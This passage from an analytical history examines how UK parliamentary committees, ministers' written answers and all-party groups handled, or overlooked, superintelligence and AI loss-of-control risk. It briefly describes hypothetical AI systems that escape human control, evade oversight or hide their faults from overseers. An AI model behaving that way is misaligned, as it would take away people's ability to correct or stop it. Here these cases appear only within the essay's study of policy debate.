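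Beard called himself an "existential risk expert", but the members did not ask him about superintelligence and he did not bring it up. In his first answer, he pointed out that people also depend on farming technology and that generating electricity was driving climate change. Recent news was probably part of the reason superintelligence did not come up. A mob had stormed the US Capitol a week earlier, and the hack that Browne asked about was a few weeks old. Browne also said that a recent article by Thornhill had influenced some of the questions.

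Gorski came closest to the problem of control. She explained that a system which keeps learning can drift away from the behaviour its developers expect, so they have to keep monitoring it. She added that predictable behaviour was not enough, because an AI could be "trustworthy but reliably nefarious", doing appalling things exactly as programmed. Bostrom's machine for settling the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case. Gorski was talking about software that inspects engine parts, and she thought the general conversation about AI was not yet mature enough for "proper questions about safety". Viscount Thurso called her answer "a massive amount to digest", and the committee moved on.

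Cave and Beard were more useful on the risk assessment itself. Cave said officials had singled out only two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation, whereas AI was a general technology like steam. He imagined a committee 200 years earlier that worried about exploding engines and hands caught in gears but missed industrial warfare and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to list the outcomes they wanted to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and then ask how each technology might contribute to them. Officials using this approach would consider superintelligence only if they listed something like loss of human control, which Cave's examples did not include.

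Beard criticised the short horizon. He said technological risks needed action now, although they would not reach their full extent for years. He gave the example of the Ministry of Defence, which assessed new technologies when it bought them but considered only current conditions, not how they would interact with technologies 10, 20 or 30 years later.

He also said that trained forecasters could make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but that he knew of no real evidence that anyone was better than anyone else beyond that. This makes it hard to see how officials could simply extend their likelihood scores to 20 years. Beard proposed instead that people with different knowledge meet and agree on priorities through a structured, open process. Thornhill, who sat on a panel that tried to forecast which technologies would matter most, said its discussions broke down as soon as somebody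 mentioned combining two of them. Willetts observed that the witnesses had begun by stressing how important it was to spot such connections and were ending by saying how hard it was.

Whittlestone and Hobson's written evidence, *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, explained how they classified extreme risks, including global catastrophic and existential ones. CSER, where Beard worked, also published a briefing for the government's planned resilience strategy. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* included AI among the extreme risks and suggested that pandemics and emerging technologies might be an even graver threat than climate change.

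### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021 and, like the AI committee before it, ceased to exist the same day. It listed AI among the case studies on which it had taken evidence, along with biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. The report has boxed studies of climate change, solar storms, biological security, Covid-19, an Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire, but none of AI. In the summary, the committee warned about the "malicious deployment" of technologies that people could use for good or ill, which is a risk of misuse rather than loss of control.

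The committee defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would damage many aspects of society and "compromise the achievement of the strategic objectives set by the Government". The definition is wide enough to include superintelligence and human extinction, but it does not distinguish between national disasters that allow recovery and disasters from which nobody would recover.

That distinction matters because the committee's main remedy was resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Members argued that since nobody can predict every disaster, the government should spend less effort on separate scenarios and more on general preparedness. This makes sense for power cuts, which create much the same trouble whether a storm or a hacker causes them. It would help much less against a superintelligent machine, because people can recover only if they are still in charge,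 though sturdier networks might slow down a rogue machine like the one Rees described in 2016.

The committee had concluded that the government's risk assessment method failed to account for long-term risks and was biased against those with low likelihood and high impact. It recommended extending the basic horizon from two years to five, reassessing risks annually, and making a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, the most significant risks and those whose timing nobody could predict. Superintelligence fits at least two of these descriptions. A 15-year assessment made in 2021 would have run to 2036, and the surveys Owen Cotton-Barratt had cited to MPs gave AGI some chance of arriving before then, so officials who took them seriously would have had to consider AGI.

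The committee also wanted officials to assess how vulnerable the country was to each risk, and to use several scenarios where one was not enough. This would reduce the reliance on likelihood scores. For example, officials could assess whether anyone would be able to switch off a machine that escaped control, even if they could not estimate how likely an escape was.

Two further proposals dealt with the reasons governments neglect distant dangers. One was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would audit departments and commission research. The other was a spending target for resilience. The Treasury discounts future benefits when it judges whether spending is worthwhile. At its standard rate of 3.5% a year, preventing £100 of damage in 30 years' time is worth about £36 today. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, told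 the committee that this method was unsuited to rare catastrophes. He also doubted that a minister for resilience could solve the problem, because the minister would lack the rank to make the Chancellor pay for "something that is not happening".

### The government's response

The government replied on 17 March 2022, six weeks after the two-month target. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) rejected only two of the 30 recommendations outright: that operators of critical infrastructure should have a legal duty to publish continuity plans, and that the state should pay emergency volunteers for missed work. Neither the recommendations nor the replies mention AI. In 2018, too, the AI committee had not asked about superintelligence and ministers had not offered a view on it.

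Ministers agreed to assess risks over longer periods, "up to 5 years", where appropriate. They said this was impossible for some risks, particularly malicious ones, because the uncertainty became unacceptable beyond two years. They did not adopt the 15-year assessment, but promised to treat chronic risks separately, using a different method. Superintelligence would still be too far off for the main assessment. It might also fit poorly on the chronic list, since an intelligence explosion, if one happened, would be sudden.

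Ministers promised only to consider the independent office further. They also announced a study of how long-term trends, such as an ageing population or the use of digital technology, might create new risks. Officials could have included advanced AI in that study, though nobody had asked them to.

### The debate of January 2023

The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, 13 months after its publication and six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 14 peers who spoke before the minister, only Clement-Jones mentioned AGI. Rees wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead, but talked about engineered viruses, cyberattacks and accidental nuclear war. Lord Mair, an engineer, mentioned AI as a way to monitor ageing bridges and dams.

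Clement-Jones said Rees's writing had encouraged him to join the committee, which he hoped would address "extreme and existential risks", particularly from technologies such as AI. Instead, he said, members found a system whose outlook rarely extended beyond two years. He named AGI and climate change as risks to future generations for which planning was inadequate. He may have become more worried since 2018, when he distanced his AI committee from Elon Musk's warnings, or ChatGPT may have affected his memory of what he had hoped for in 2020. Either way, the inquiry he described had not done what he wanted. At its one hearing on technology, he had asked about regulation.

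Neville-Rolfe, who had not addressed Rees's warning in 2016, said that the government was working to improve resilience to "chronic risks and vulnerabilities", and gave climate change and AI as examples. This was a small advance on ministers' written response ten months earlier, which had not named AI, though she did not say what the danger from AI was. When a peer interrupted to ask whether officials would look further ahead than five years, she agreed that the next five were "the main focus" and offered to discuss it with him later.

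## Parliamentary questions and what ministers answered

Select committees made no recommendations about superintelligence, so ministers could reply to every report without discussing it. Any MP or peer could have asked ministers about it directly by tabling a written question, which requires neither colleagues' agreement nor a slot in a debate.

Members who asked about AI were often concerned with much more immediate matters than superintelligence. In May 2019 the schools minister, Nick Gibb, answered a question about his department's view of the potential benefit of AI in the classroom. He said that some schools were using AI to support teaching and automate marking, but that its impact was "largely unevidenced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2019). In April 2021 the Labour MP Darren Jones asked about the Global Partnership on AI, an international body Britain had helped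 to found. The reply, which the website Streetguide reproduces, listed working groups on data governance, commercialisation, the future of work, responsible AI and the pandemic. Jones had not asked about research on controlling advanced AI, though it might have fitted under "responsible AI".

Oral questions could be just as practical. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about ethics in technology* (2020) records one the bishop asked on 9 September 2020 about the benefits and risks of using AI against Covid-19. He had told the House two years earlier that AGI used to keep him awake at night, but he based this question on a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Baroness Barran began her answer by saying AI had played "a very important role" in the response to the virus.

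Members table so many questions that a few examples cannot prove nobody asked about superintelligence between 2016 and 2022. A run of questions from June 2021, when at least 11 departments had to answer the same one, is a better guide than these examples to how ministers dealt with the dangers of AI.

### The questions of June 2021

The series of questions began on 9 June with two about national policy. An MP asked the digital department whether the government was seeking international standards and safeguards on "the development of artificial intelligence". The wording was promising, because safeguards on development could limit what companies build as well as how customers use it. The business department was asked whether it had a strategy for Britain to lead the world in research, regulation and "safe adoption".

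Matt Warman replied for the digital department and Amanda Solloway for the business department. Both opened with the same sentence, saying that AI could "transform our lives, unlock high-skilled jobs, and increase productivity". According to Parallel Parliament, Warman then praised Britain's "innovation-friendly" regulation, listed the international bodies in which Britain was discussing AI ethics, and finished with guidelines for public bodies that buy AI.

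Solloway said a national AI strategy would come out later that year. One of its aims would be "resilience in the face of change". According to Parallel Parliament, she meant skills, talent and research, which would help workers who had lost their jobs more than they would help a country that had lost control of an AI system. She also mentioned the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent body that advised on rules for new technology. It was working on fusion energy, drones, gene technologies and medical devices, and tentatively planned to look at AI only in health care.

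On 10 June departments were asked how much they used AI and what they had spent on it. The next day they were asked what assessment each had made of the potential "threats" and "opportunities" of AI "in respect of their Department’s responsibilities". The wording was the same for every department, so one MP probably tabled the whole set.

| Department | Main content of the answer | How the department took the question |
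| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Guides for public bodies and a review of biased algorithms | Redirected it to ethics |
| Health and Social Care | A laboratory for AI in the health service, and £140 million of awards | Redirected it to ethics and funding |
| Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | Controls on its own digital spending | As a question about its own IT |
| Home Office | Checks on its own systems | As a question about its own IT |
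| Education | Guidance on automated decisions, and its own experimental software | As a question about its own IT |
| Cabinet Office | No central figures on spending, and a link to guidance | As a question about its own IT |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | A link to the same guidance | As a question about its own IT |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Diplomacy, and "security and ethical risks" | On its terms, at least in part |
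| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | Two teams that watch new technologies | On its terms, but briefly |
| Scotland Office | No assessment | On its terms |
| Wales Office | No assessment | On its terms |

None of them mentioned machines that surpass human abilities or escape human control. The MP had not mentioned such machines either, so the question does not meet the counting rule, although the word "threats" allowed a minister to bring them up.

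Warman, the minister who replied, had sat on the Commons science committee during its 2016 inquiry. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2021), he said that the government was aware of "a broad range of views on the potential of artificial intelligence" and was informed of the technology's "risks and threats".

Warman did not describe the views or say who held them. They might have included Bostrom's, but the phrase could equally refer to a disagreement about productivity, and it did not commit the government to anything. Most of the rest of the answer was about the public sector: a review of its adoption of AI, a guide to using AI, and a seven-point framework for civil servants who automate decisions. The only specific danger he named was bias, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had reviewed.

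Solloway answered for the business department, which shared responsibility for national AI policy with Warman's through a joint unit called the Office for AI. Yet in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2021), she discussed only threats from the department's own use of AI, which officials would consider when they approved spending on digital services. She said that they treated AI as "novel and contentious", which is Whitehall's usual label for spending that needs extra approval rather than a judgement on the technology.

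The question of 10 June probably explains some of this. Julia Lopez answered it for the Cabinet Office, saying that "the information requested on spend" was not held centrally (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2021). The department's answer about threats opens with the same sentence, although that question was not about spending, so somebody had evidently reused the earlier reply (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

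Gibb's answer about threats, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Education* (2021), similarly ends with a passage on experimental software for internal use. Much of that passage also appears in his answer about spending from the same day. Officials apparently handled the two questions together, so the one about threats received an answer partly about computing. This looks more like haste than a policy of avoiding the subject.

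The Cabinet Office's mistake is still revealing because the department housed the National Security Risk Assessment and was the only one whose responsibilities included comparing threats to the whole country. If officials had read the question with that work in mind, they could have said whether the assessment included AI, or at least whether anyone had considered it. Instead, they sent the MP a link to guidance on using AI in the public sector.

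Three departments used almost the same sentence to introduce that guidance. In Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2021), it was Eddie Hughes's entire reply to an MP who had asked about threats and opportunities. Hughes wrote that "the opportunities and considerations associated with the use of AI continue to be explored", using "considerations" where the MP had asked about threats.

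Haste is a weaker explanation for the Home Office's reply. The department oversees policing and counter-terrorism, and the Lords AI committee had warned three years earlier about criminals using AI, so the Home Office had an obvious threat to discuss. In Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2021), Kit Malthouse instead lists the checks officials make on their own systems, such as whether an algorithm treats groups equally and protects people's data.

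Answering for the health department, Nadine Dorries wrote that AI could make "a significant difference" to care. She did not say what unsafe AI might do, but according to Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021), she said the health service's AI laboratory existed to ensure that only "safe and ethical AI" came into use, and that it was working with regulators.

James Cleverly gave the fullest answer to the question as it was asked. In Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2021), he gave an example of an opportunity, a system called Hala that used AI to identify and predict airstrikes in Syria to save lives. He also said that the department was working to reduce AI's "security and ethical risks". The specific concerns he mentioned were individual rights, data privacy and harm from automated decisions, and he did not explain the security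 risks.

The environment department said it kept "a high-level, persistent watch on emerging technologies" through an innovation team and the futures team in its chief scientific adviser's office. It was therefore "aware of the general threats and opportunities afforded by AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*. It did not name any of the threats.

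The Scotland and Wales Offices answered most directly. Each said in a single sentence that it had made no assessment of AI in respect of its responsibilities (Parallel Parliament, *Scotland Office*, 2021; Parallel Parliament, *Wales Office*, 2021). Neither office had any reason to make one, but their replies suggest that departments could answer "no assessment", and some larger departments might have done so with less guidance to cite.

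The MP's wording partly explains the poor results. The MP asked about each department's responsibilities, which invited ministers to describe their own department's work, and no department was responsible for superintelligence. The answers are good evidence that officials did not think of superintelligence when they saw the words "threats" and "artificial intelligence" together, but much weaker evidence that anyone in government had considered the danger and dismissed it.

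### The National AI Strategy

Some officials had considered it. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, three months after these answers, was mainly a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". But the government also said in it that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose aims do not match human interests.

Ministers now had an approved line on the subject, but they do not seem to have been eager to use it in Parliament. Dorries, the new culture secretary, presented the strategy to the Commons in a written statement, saying that AI would be "central to how we drive growth and enrich lives" (UK Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021). Lord Parkinson repeated the statement, which included a tribute to Alan Turing, Ada Lovelace and DeepMind, in the Lords on 11 October (UK Parliament).

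An MP asked how workers would share in the productivity gains from AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Chris Philp, Warman's successor, cited the strategy as proof that Britain would keep its "global leadership" in developing and adopting the technology. He did not mention AGI, but he had no particular reason to in an answer about wages.

On 20 October, according to Streetguide, the Conservative MP Nick Fletcher opened a Westminster Hall debate on how AI would affect the economy and society. The science minister, George Freeman, thanked him for speaking up for people's "fears, worries, anxieties and concerns". Freeman told MPs that computers had once caused great fear of mass redundancy but had then created hundreds of thousands of jobs. He expected AI to do the same if the government got regulation and skills right.

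The dangers Freeman discussed came from people. He worried about industrial espionage and about leaving the West open to "dark forces", and he was travelling to Portsmouth that afternoon to promote an international framework for the safe use of AI. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he said of air traffic that computers stop planes from hitting each other but "it is important to have pilots when there is an emergency". He cited the strategy twice but did not mention AGI.

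He also noticed that no opposition members were present. Their absence is only weak evidence about their interest in AI, because usually only the member who requested the debate and the minister speak in short Westminster Hall debates.

The clearest missed opportunity came in the debate of May 2022, when Lord Browne brought up AGI and Parkinson could have replied by repeating one sentence from the government's own strategy. Another minister may have repeated it to Parliament at some other time, but it was evidently not a standard part of the briefing.

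### Answers from 2023 to 2026

On 9 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, an MP asked the new science and technology department what assessment it had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems", and what it was doing to support research on AI safety. The question was about AGI, though it did not use the term. Paul Scully replied for the department without using the line from the strategy, which would have answered the question.

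Scully replied that the government was preparing a white paper on regulation. It would rely on existing regulators and concentrate on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself", according to Parallel Parliament. This is a sensible rule for most software, because the same program may be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a hospital. It suits human-level machines less well, because the machine itself might act against people's wishes, perhaps during testing, before any regulated industry used it.

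He did say that the government would monitor "both immediate and long term AI risks". He also mentioned £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for research into "safe and ethical AI". The council mostly funds work in subjects such as philosophy, law and design, whereas checking what a learning system will do is mostly a problem for mathematicians and engineers.

Scully was more explicit that June, when an MP asked about artificial consciousness. According to Parallel Parliament, he brought up AGI himself and distinguished it from existing AI, which he said learned from data and found patterns that people could not always see. He said some existing systems, including the generative AI then in use, did "less-specific tasks", but this was "not the same as AGI".

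The distinction was correct, but Scully used it to play the subject down. He said experts disagreed about whether and when AGI would arrive, and that although some people thought AGI and artificial consciousness "theoretically possible, many researchers disagree". By grouping the two, he made AGI sound more speculative than it was. A machine could match people at every task without being conscious, and the AI researchers whose forecasts MPs had heard in 2016 treated AGI as a real prospect. In 2021 the government had taken the risk seriously without settling whether AGI was possible.

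By 2025 ministers were more willing to talk about the danger. In July Feryal Clark wrote that the government was "hugely optimistic" about AI but that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks", according to Parallel Parliament. That October a peer asked whether the government had assessed the risks of superintelligent AI to national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered on 7 November that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously".

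She added that the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the most serious risks from advanced AI, was gathering evidence on dangers including "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems". The full text of her 2025 answer, in Parallel Parliament, shows that she discussed superintelligence but never said whether anyone had conducted the risk assessment the member asked about.

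According to Parallel Parliament, Lloyd gave nearly the same reply on 17 December to a question about the risks of superintelligent AI, with two of the sentences in a different order. By then officials had a stock answer on superintelligence, as they'd had on jobs and productivity in June 2021. It went little further than the strategy had four years before. The bigger changes were that ministers now gave this answer to Parliament when members asked, and that an institution had the job of finding out more.

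The House of Lords took an oral question on superintelligent AI on 26 January 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and the AI Security Institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Hunt urged the government to talk to other countries about safety controls. Five more members asked about regulation, ethics, jobs and diplomacy during the ten-minute slot.

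One member asked for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, like Mary Warnock's on embryology. The Oxford and Cambridge research centres had asked MPs for such a commission almost ten years earlier. The minister praised the AI Security Institute's work but did not take up the idea. Another member asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had not begun consulting on the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models. The minister answered that existing regulators were already acting, citing data protection guidance and a scheme for testing AI in medical devices.

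Ministers kept to the same approach in the Commons. On 20 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through the AI Security Institute, "robust regulation at the point of use" and an industry that checks AI systems. According to Westminster Brief, the next speaker cited warnings from scientists and Nobel laureates that advanced AI could pose existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats".

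## All-party groups and meetings at Westminster

Researchers who worried about superintelligence could talk to MPs and peers directly at meetings of all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), without waiting for a minister's answer or a committee's invitation. Two groups had an obvious interest in the subject. The APPG on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) was the main forum for members who followed the technology, and the APPG for Future Generations was concerned with threats to people not yet born. In practice, APPG AI said little about catastrophe, while the Future Generations group discussed catastrophic risks with little mention of AI.

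| | APPG AI | APPG for Future Generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Began in January 2017 and registered that March | Cambridge students founded it in October 2017 and launched it in January 2018 |
| Leading members | Stephen Metcalfe (Conservative), Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Daniel Zeichner and later Bambos Charalambous (both Labour), Lord Bird and Lord Rees (crossbenchers) |
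| Secretariat | Big Innovation Centre, a consultancy | Students and volunteers, then paid staff from March 2019 |
| Main funders | Accountancy, law and technology firms | Two charitable funds concerned with humanity's long-term future |
| Closest approach to superintelligence | A discussion of "strong AI" at its first meeting | A meeting on AI safety in July 2018 |

### The group on artificial intelligence

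The AI group's registered purpose was to address the "economic, social and ethical implications" of developing and using AI, according to Parallel Parliament. Superintelligence would have fitted under any of the three. In a September 2017 overview, APPG AI (2017) described the task in more commercial terms, saying the group would look at "new industry norms" and how companies would trade services such as insurance, energy and legal advice.

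Companies paid for most of this. The first funders also included Barclays, KPMG, the law firm Olswang and Oxford University, which employed Nick Bostrom and Michael Wooldridge. Microsoft and Oracle contributed in 2020. By 2022 the money came mostly from consultancies, law firms and the British Standards Institution. Consultancies and law firms advise clients on how to adopt AI and comply with the rules on it, so they had good reason to want meetings on those subjects.

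In October 2018 The Register (2018), a technology news site, complained that the group had lent its name to a 2,200-page report by two consultancies, the Big Innovation Centre and Deep Knowledge Analytics. The site objected that both had a stake in the industry's success, and it mocked the group for having "no doubts" that AI would bring practical benefits. This is a fair criticism of the group's optimism, but it does not show that funders kept superintelligence off the agenda, because academics with no commercial stake gave the group much the same advice.

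The group held seven evidence meetings in 2017. The first was on what AI is, and the next two were on automated decisions and the ownership of data. APPG AI's *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017) covers the fourth meeting, held on 10 July. APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) records the discussion on 11 September, when members moved to a committee room in the Lords. The last two meetings covered jobs and inequality, and what other countries were doing.

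At the end of the year the group recommended a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, who would be responsible for data, infrastructure, skills, innovation, trade and accountability. One of the minister's objectives would be to "keep public faith high" in the technology. The group's recommendations on accountability dealt with opaque software that makes decisions on health care, jobs and credit. It also wanted an international forum to "horizon scan the future of AI technologies". The forum could have covered superintelligence, but the group did not mention it.

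APPG AI (2017) counted 1,309 participants at that year's 15 events, based on replies to invitations. It separately listed 45 MPs and seven peers. If the total includes them, parliamentarians made up about 4% of participants. Seven of the group's officers were peers, so the events may not have attracted any other peers.

### "Strong AI" at the first meeting

The group discussed general AI once, at its first evidence meeting on 20 March 2017. According to APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017), 113 people attended the meeting in a Commons committee room, and Metcalfe, who chaired it, told them that the aim was to examine what the term meant.

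Wooldridge first distinguished strong AI from weak AI, also called narrow AI. Strong AI would be the intellectual equal of a person. The experts' ideal version would also have a human body and senses, and would learn as a child does. The group called this "the Hollywood version" and gave Skynet as an example.

The speakers described general AI as an artificial person, but Bostrom's example of a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis does not need a body or a childhood. Their description made general AI sound harder to build than it might be, and easier to dismiss as science fiction.

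The participants then agreed to concentrate on narrow AI, because most existing applications were narrow. Three months later the Lords appointed their own committee on AI, chaired by Clement-Jones, which made the same choice on Wooldridge's authority. Because both bodies were led by the same politician and heard from the same professor, their lack of interest in superintelligence is closer to one piece of evidence than to two independent ones.

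The written evidence was more varied. Wooldridge saw no prospect of human-level AI in the immediate future, for much the same reasons he gave the Lords committee that October. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had written several books on AI, did not expect human-level AI, "still less, super-human intelligence", within the century. In surveys that MPs had heard about the year before, AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2050.

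Rodolfo Rosini, who ran a small AI company called Weave.AI, disagreed with the group's approach and urged it to ignore the distinction between general and specialised AI. He argued that computers had steadily become more flexible and needed less supervision, and that this trend would continue until they could handle any task. He thought a superintelligent AI was "possibly one of the last technologies mankind will have to invent".

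Irving Good had written something very similar in 1965, but with the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Rosini, the only contributor who took superintelligence seriously, left the proviso out. By wanting the technology "under our control", he meant Britain's control rather than America's or China's, so he was worried that another country would build it first.

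No officer is recorded as raising the danger that evening, although one of them, Chris Green, had asked about value alignment at the Commons committee's hearing ten months earlier. After this single meeting, the group concluded that the opportunities of AI "far outweigh the risks", provided people dealt with employment, inequality and privacy.

In September 2021 the government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, which gave members a better reason to return to the subject. The group had held three meetings that summer on what the strategy should contain. On 14 March 2022 it met online to ask five experts what was in the strategy and what was missing. In a survey beforehand, 53% of respondents had chosen governing AI as the most important of the strategy's three themes.

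APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) makes six recommendations about skills, diversity, co-operation, standards, research spending and data. Wooldridge, speaking again, was concerned that many state schools did not offer further maths, which top universities wanted from applicants. He said that only 37 black students had received the highest grade in the subject in the latest year with figures. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce came nearest to discussing the long term when she said that regulation should cover AI "beyond existing applications". Owen Cotton-Barratt had told MPs something similar in 2016, but Gorski was talking about growth in industries such as defence.

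A guest may well have mentioned superintelligence at one of the group's many other meetings, but the group did not make it a theme in its first year or include it in its recommendations when the strategy gave the group an opportunity. Of the three peers who took the danger seriously in the 2018 Lords debate, only the Earl of Erroll became an officer of the group, and he joined in March 2022.

### The group for future generations

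The second group started as a student research project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, of a Cambridge society that Rees's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had helped to create, studied how countries represent people not yet born. They included AI among the possible causes of catastrophe. The first of their seven recommendations was an all-party group, according to *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), an article by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD). They also wanted an assessment of long-term risks for every bill and, eventually, a joint select committee of both Houses.

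The founding meeting elected four officers, the minimum the rules required. Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, became chair and Charalambous vice-chair, and Rees and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan filled the other two posts. Rees told the meeting that most children born that year would live into the 22nd century, and that even medieval governments seemed to have planned further ahead than modern ones. Simon Beard, the CSER researcher who had sent evidence to MPs in 2016, gave AI as an example of a technology whose potential might stay unknown for years but whose development people could influence now.

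CSER said openly that its purpose was to encourage better discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk". It believed this was the first such group anywhere founded by parliamentarians rather than by governments or civil society. That gave the parliamentarians generous credit, since the students wrote in a Huffington Post article, which CSER quoted, that they themselves had "mobilized" the MPs and peers.

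Zeichner chaired a group that people in his constituency had thought of, organised and staffed. This was proper, but a conscientious local MP might do it without having any particular opinion of superintelligence, so the group's existence doesn't prove that Zeichner had one.

### "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?"

On the evening of 19 July 2018, the group held a meeting in the Commons under this title, the first of several planned on technological risks. Rees chaired the meeting and asked the audience to consider how AI would look from the 22nd century. Four researchers then spoke and disagreed about how worried people should be.

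Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and a former deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, expected AI to remain narrow. It would take over one task after another in a series of small shocks, without an intelligence explosion, while people went on co-ordinating and developing it. He feared that people would lose control by building systems so complex and interconnected that nobody understood them or knew how to secure them, but he did not think machines would seize control. He was also more afraid of people using machines to attack or oppress one another than of machines doing so themselves.

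Felten's version still counts as loss of control, since people may be unable to correct or stop a system they do not understand. He was more hopeful than Bostrom because he thought small shocks would give people time to experiment and learn. This depends on the early failures being survivable and similar to the later ones. A government that has learned to cope with faulty trading software might not know how to handle a machine that hides its faults.

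Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, doubted that any intelligence was more general than Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. AI systems could already apply it. But she stressed that intelligence is physical work done by machines, so progress depends on computing power at least as much as on new theories. Her argument counts against the idea that a mind could improve itself without limit by thought alone, but it doesn't rule out machines surpassing human level, because their owners could buy more computers. She spent most of her talk on inequality and work.

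Bostrom told the meeting that, despite what the others had said, there was a very real chance of a superior general AI within the next few decades. He said the recent excitement was about systems that learn from raw data, without people first breaking a problem into parts and writing rules for each. These systems had let AI take on a much wider range of problems, so he thought it unsafe to assume that future advances would merely repeat past ones.

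He asked policy-makers to keep intelligent systems under human control, prevent an international race, and work out whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. He said that without human control, such systems were virtually certain to harm humanity sooner or later, and that research on controlling them received far too little money. He had been less explicit about these problems with the Lords AI committee nine months earlier, when Clement-Jones asked him about the next ten years.

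Shahar Avin of CSER gave the most practical talk. He listed four things governments might try to regulate: algorithms, computer hardware, data, and the training and employment of skilled people. He said algorithms were a poor choice because ideas spread. Hardware was much easier because a few countries have most of it, though nobody knew enough about what its owners were using it for. An MP who accepted this could have asked a minister how much computing power Britain had and who was using it.

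CSER names no parliamentarian at the meeting except Rees. Others may have come, but the group was still small, with 23 members in March 2019. Even high attendance would have revealed little about members' opinions, because Felten and Bostrom disagreed and nobody asked members to vote or endorse a statement. An MP might have gone out of curiosity, to see a well-known author, or to support a colleague. The meeting is good evidence that any member who wanted to hear the argument about superintelligence in 2018 could do so.

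### What the group claimed to have achieved

The group hired staff in 2019. Its funders in 2020–21 were the Long Term Future Fund, which supports projects on behalf of effective altruist donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, Rees's co-founder at CSER. The people who funded the group, advised it and spoke at its events again came from a small circle.

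From June 2020 to June 2021 the group cost £63,500 and employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, according to Brian and Hilton, who both worked for it. Membership grew from 80 to 108, or 7.5% of all MPs and peers, short of the 10% they had hoped for. Their breakdown by party, which adds up to 107, includes 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbenchers. They called the membership fairly balanced, though the Conservatives had a large majority in the Commons at the time.

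Median attendance at meetings was 13 parliamentarians, which compares well with the AI group's figures for 2017, though online meetings during the pandemic were easier to join. Seven MPs were highly engaged.

Little of the group's work that year concerned AI. The staff spent about a quarter of their time on the campaign for Lord Bird's future generations bill and about an eighth on a paper about how the government manages risk. None of the events that Brian and Hilton summarised was specifically about AI, though the launch of *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks, may have touched on it.

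The staff also drafted words for members to say in the chamber. In May 2021 the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse used some in a debate on the Queen's Speech, calling for a national risk assessment covering the next 25 years. She listed "risks from future technologies" between nuclear proliferation and pandemics. That phrase is too vague to meet the counting rule. Her speech also shows that several members could make the same point in Hansard because one office had written to all of them, although each would still have had to think it worth saying.

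Brian and Hilton claimed two policy successes for the year. The first was in Scotland, where they had helped the MP Philippa Whitford draft a resolution on future generations for the Scottish National Party's conference. The party passed it and then promised a similar law in its manifesto, though the promise had little to do with AI. Brian and Hilton gave the group 95% of the credit. But they also reported that other charities had probably persuaded the party to replace "future generations" in the bill's title with "sustainable development", so those charities presumably had more than 5% of the influence over the bill.

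The second success, which matters more here, was the government's promise in its March 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy "to review our approach to risk assessment". The group's paper had recommended changes to that approach. Brian and Hilton gave the group 85% of the credit and estimated about a one-in-three chance that the review of risk assessment would have happened anyway.

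Brian and Sam Hilton's best evidence is a letter in which the deputy national security adviser thanked Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. They also cited the senior officials who attended the paper's launch in February 2021, but the Cabinet Office had already told them privately in November 2020 about a review of its methods. By then, officials were eight months into a pandemic for which their risk assessment had not prepared them, and a Lords committee had just begun to examine it. Brian and Hilton suspected that success had come easily because the government was already planning something similar. The paper probably helped to shape a review that officials already had strong reasons to hold.

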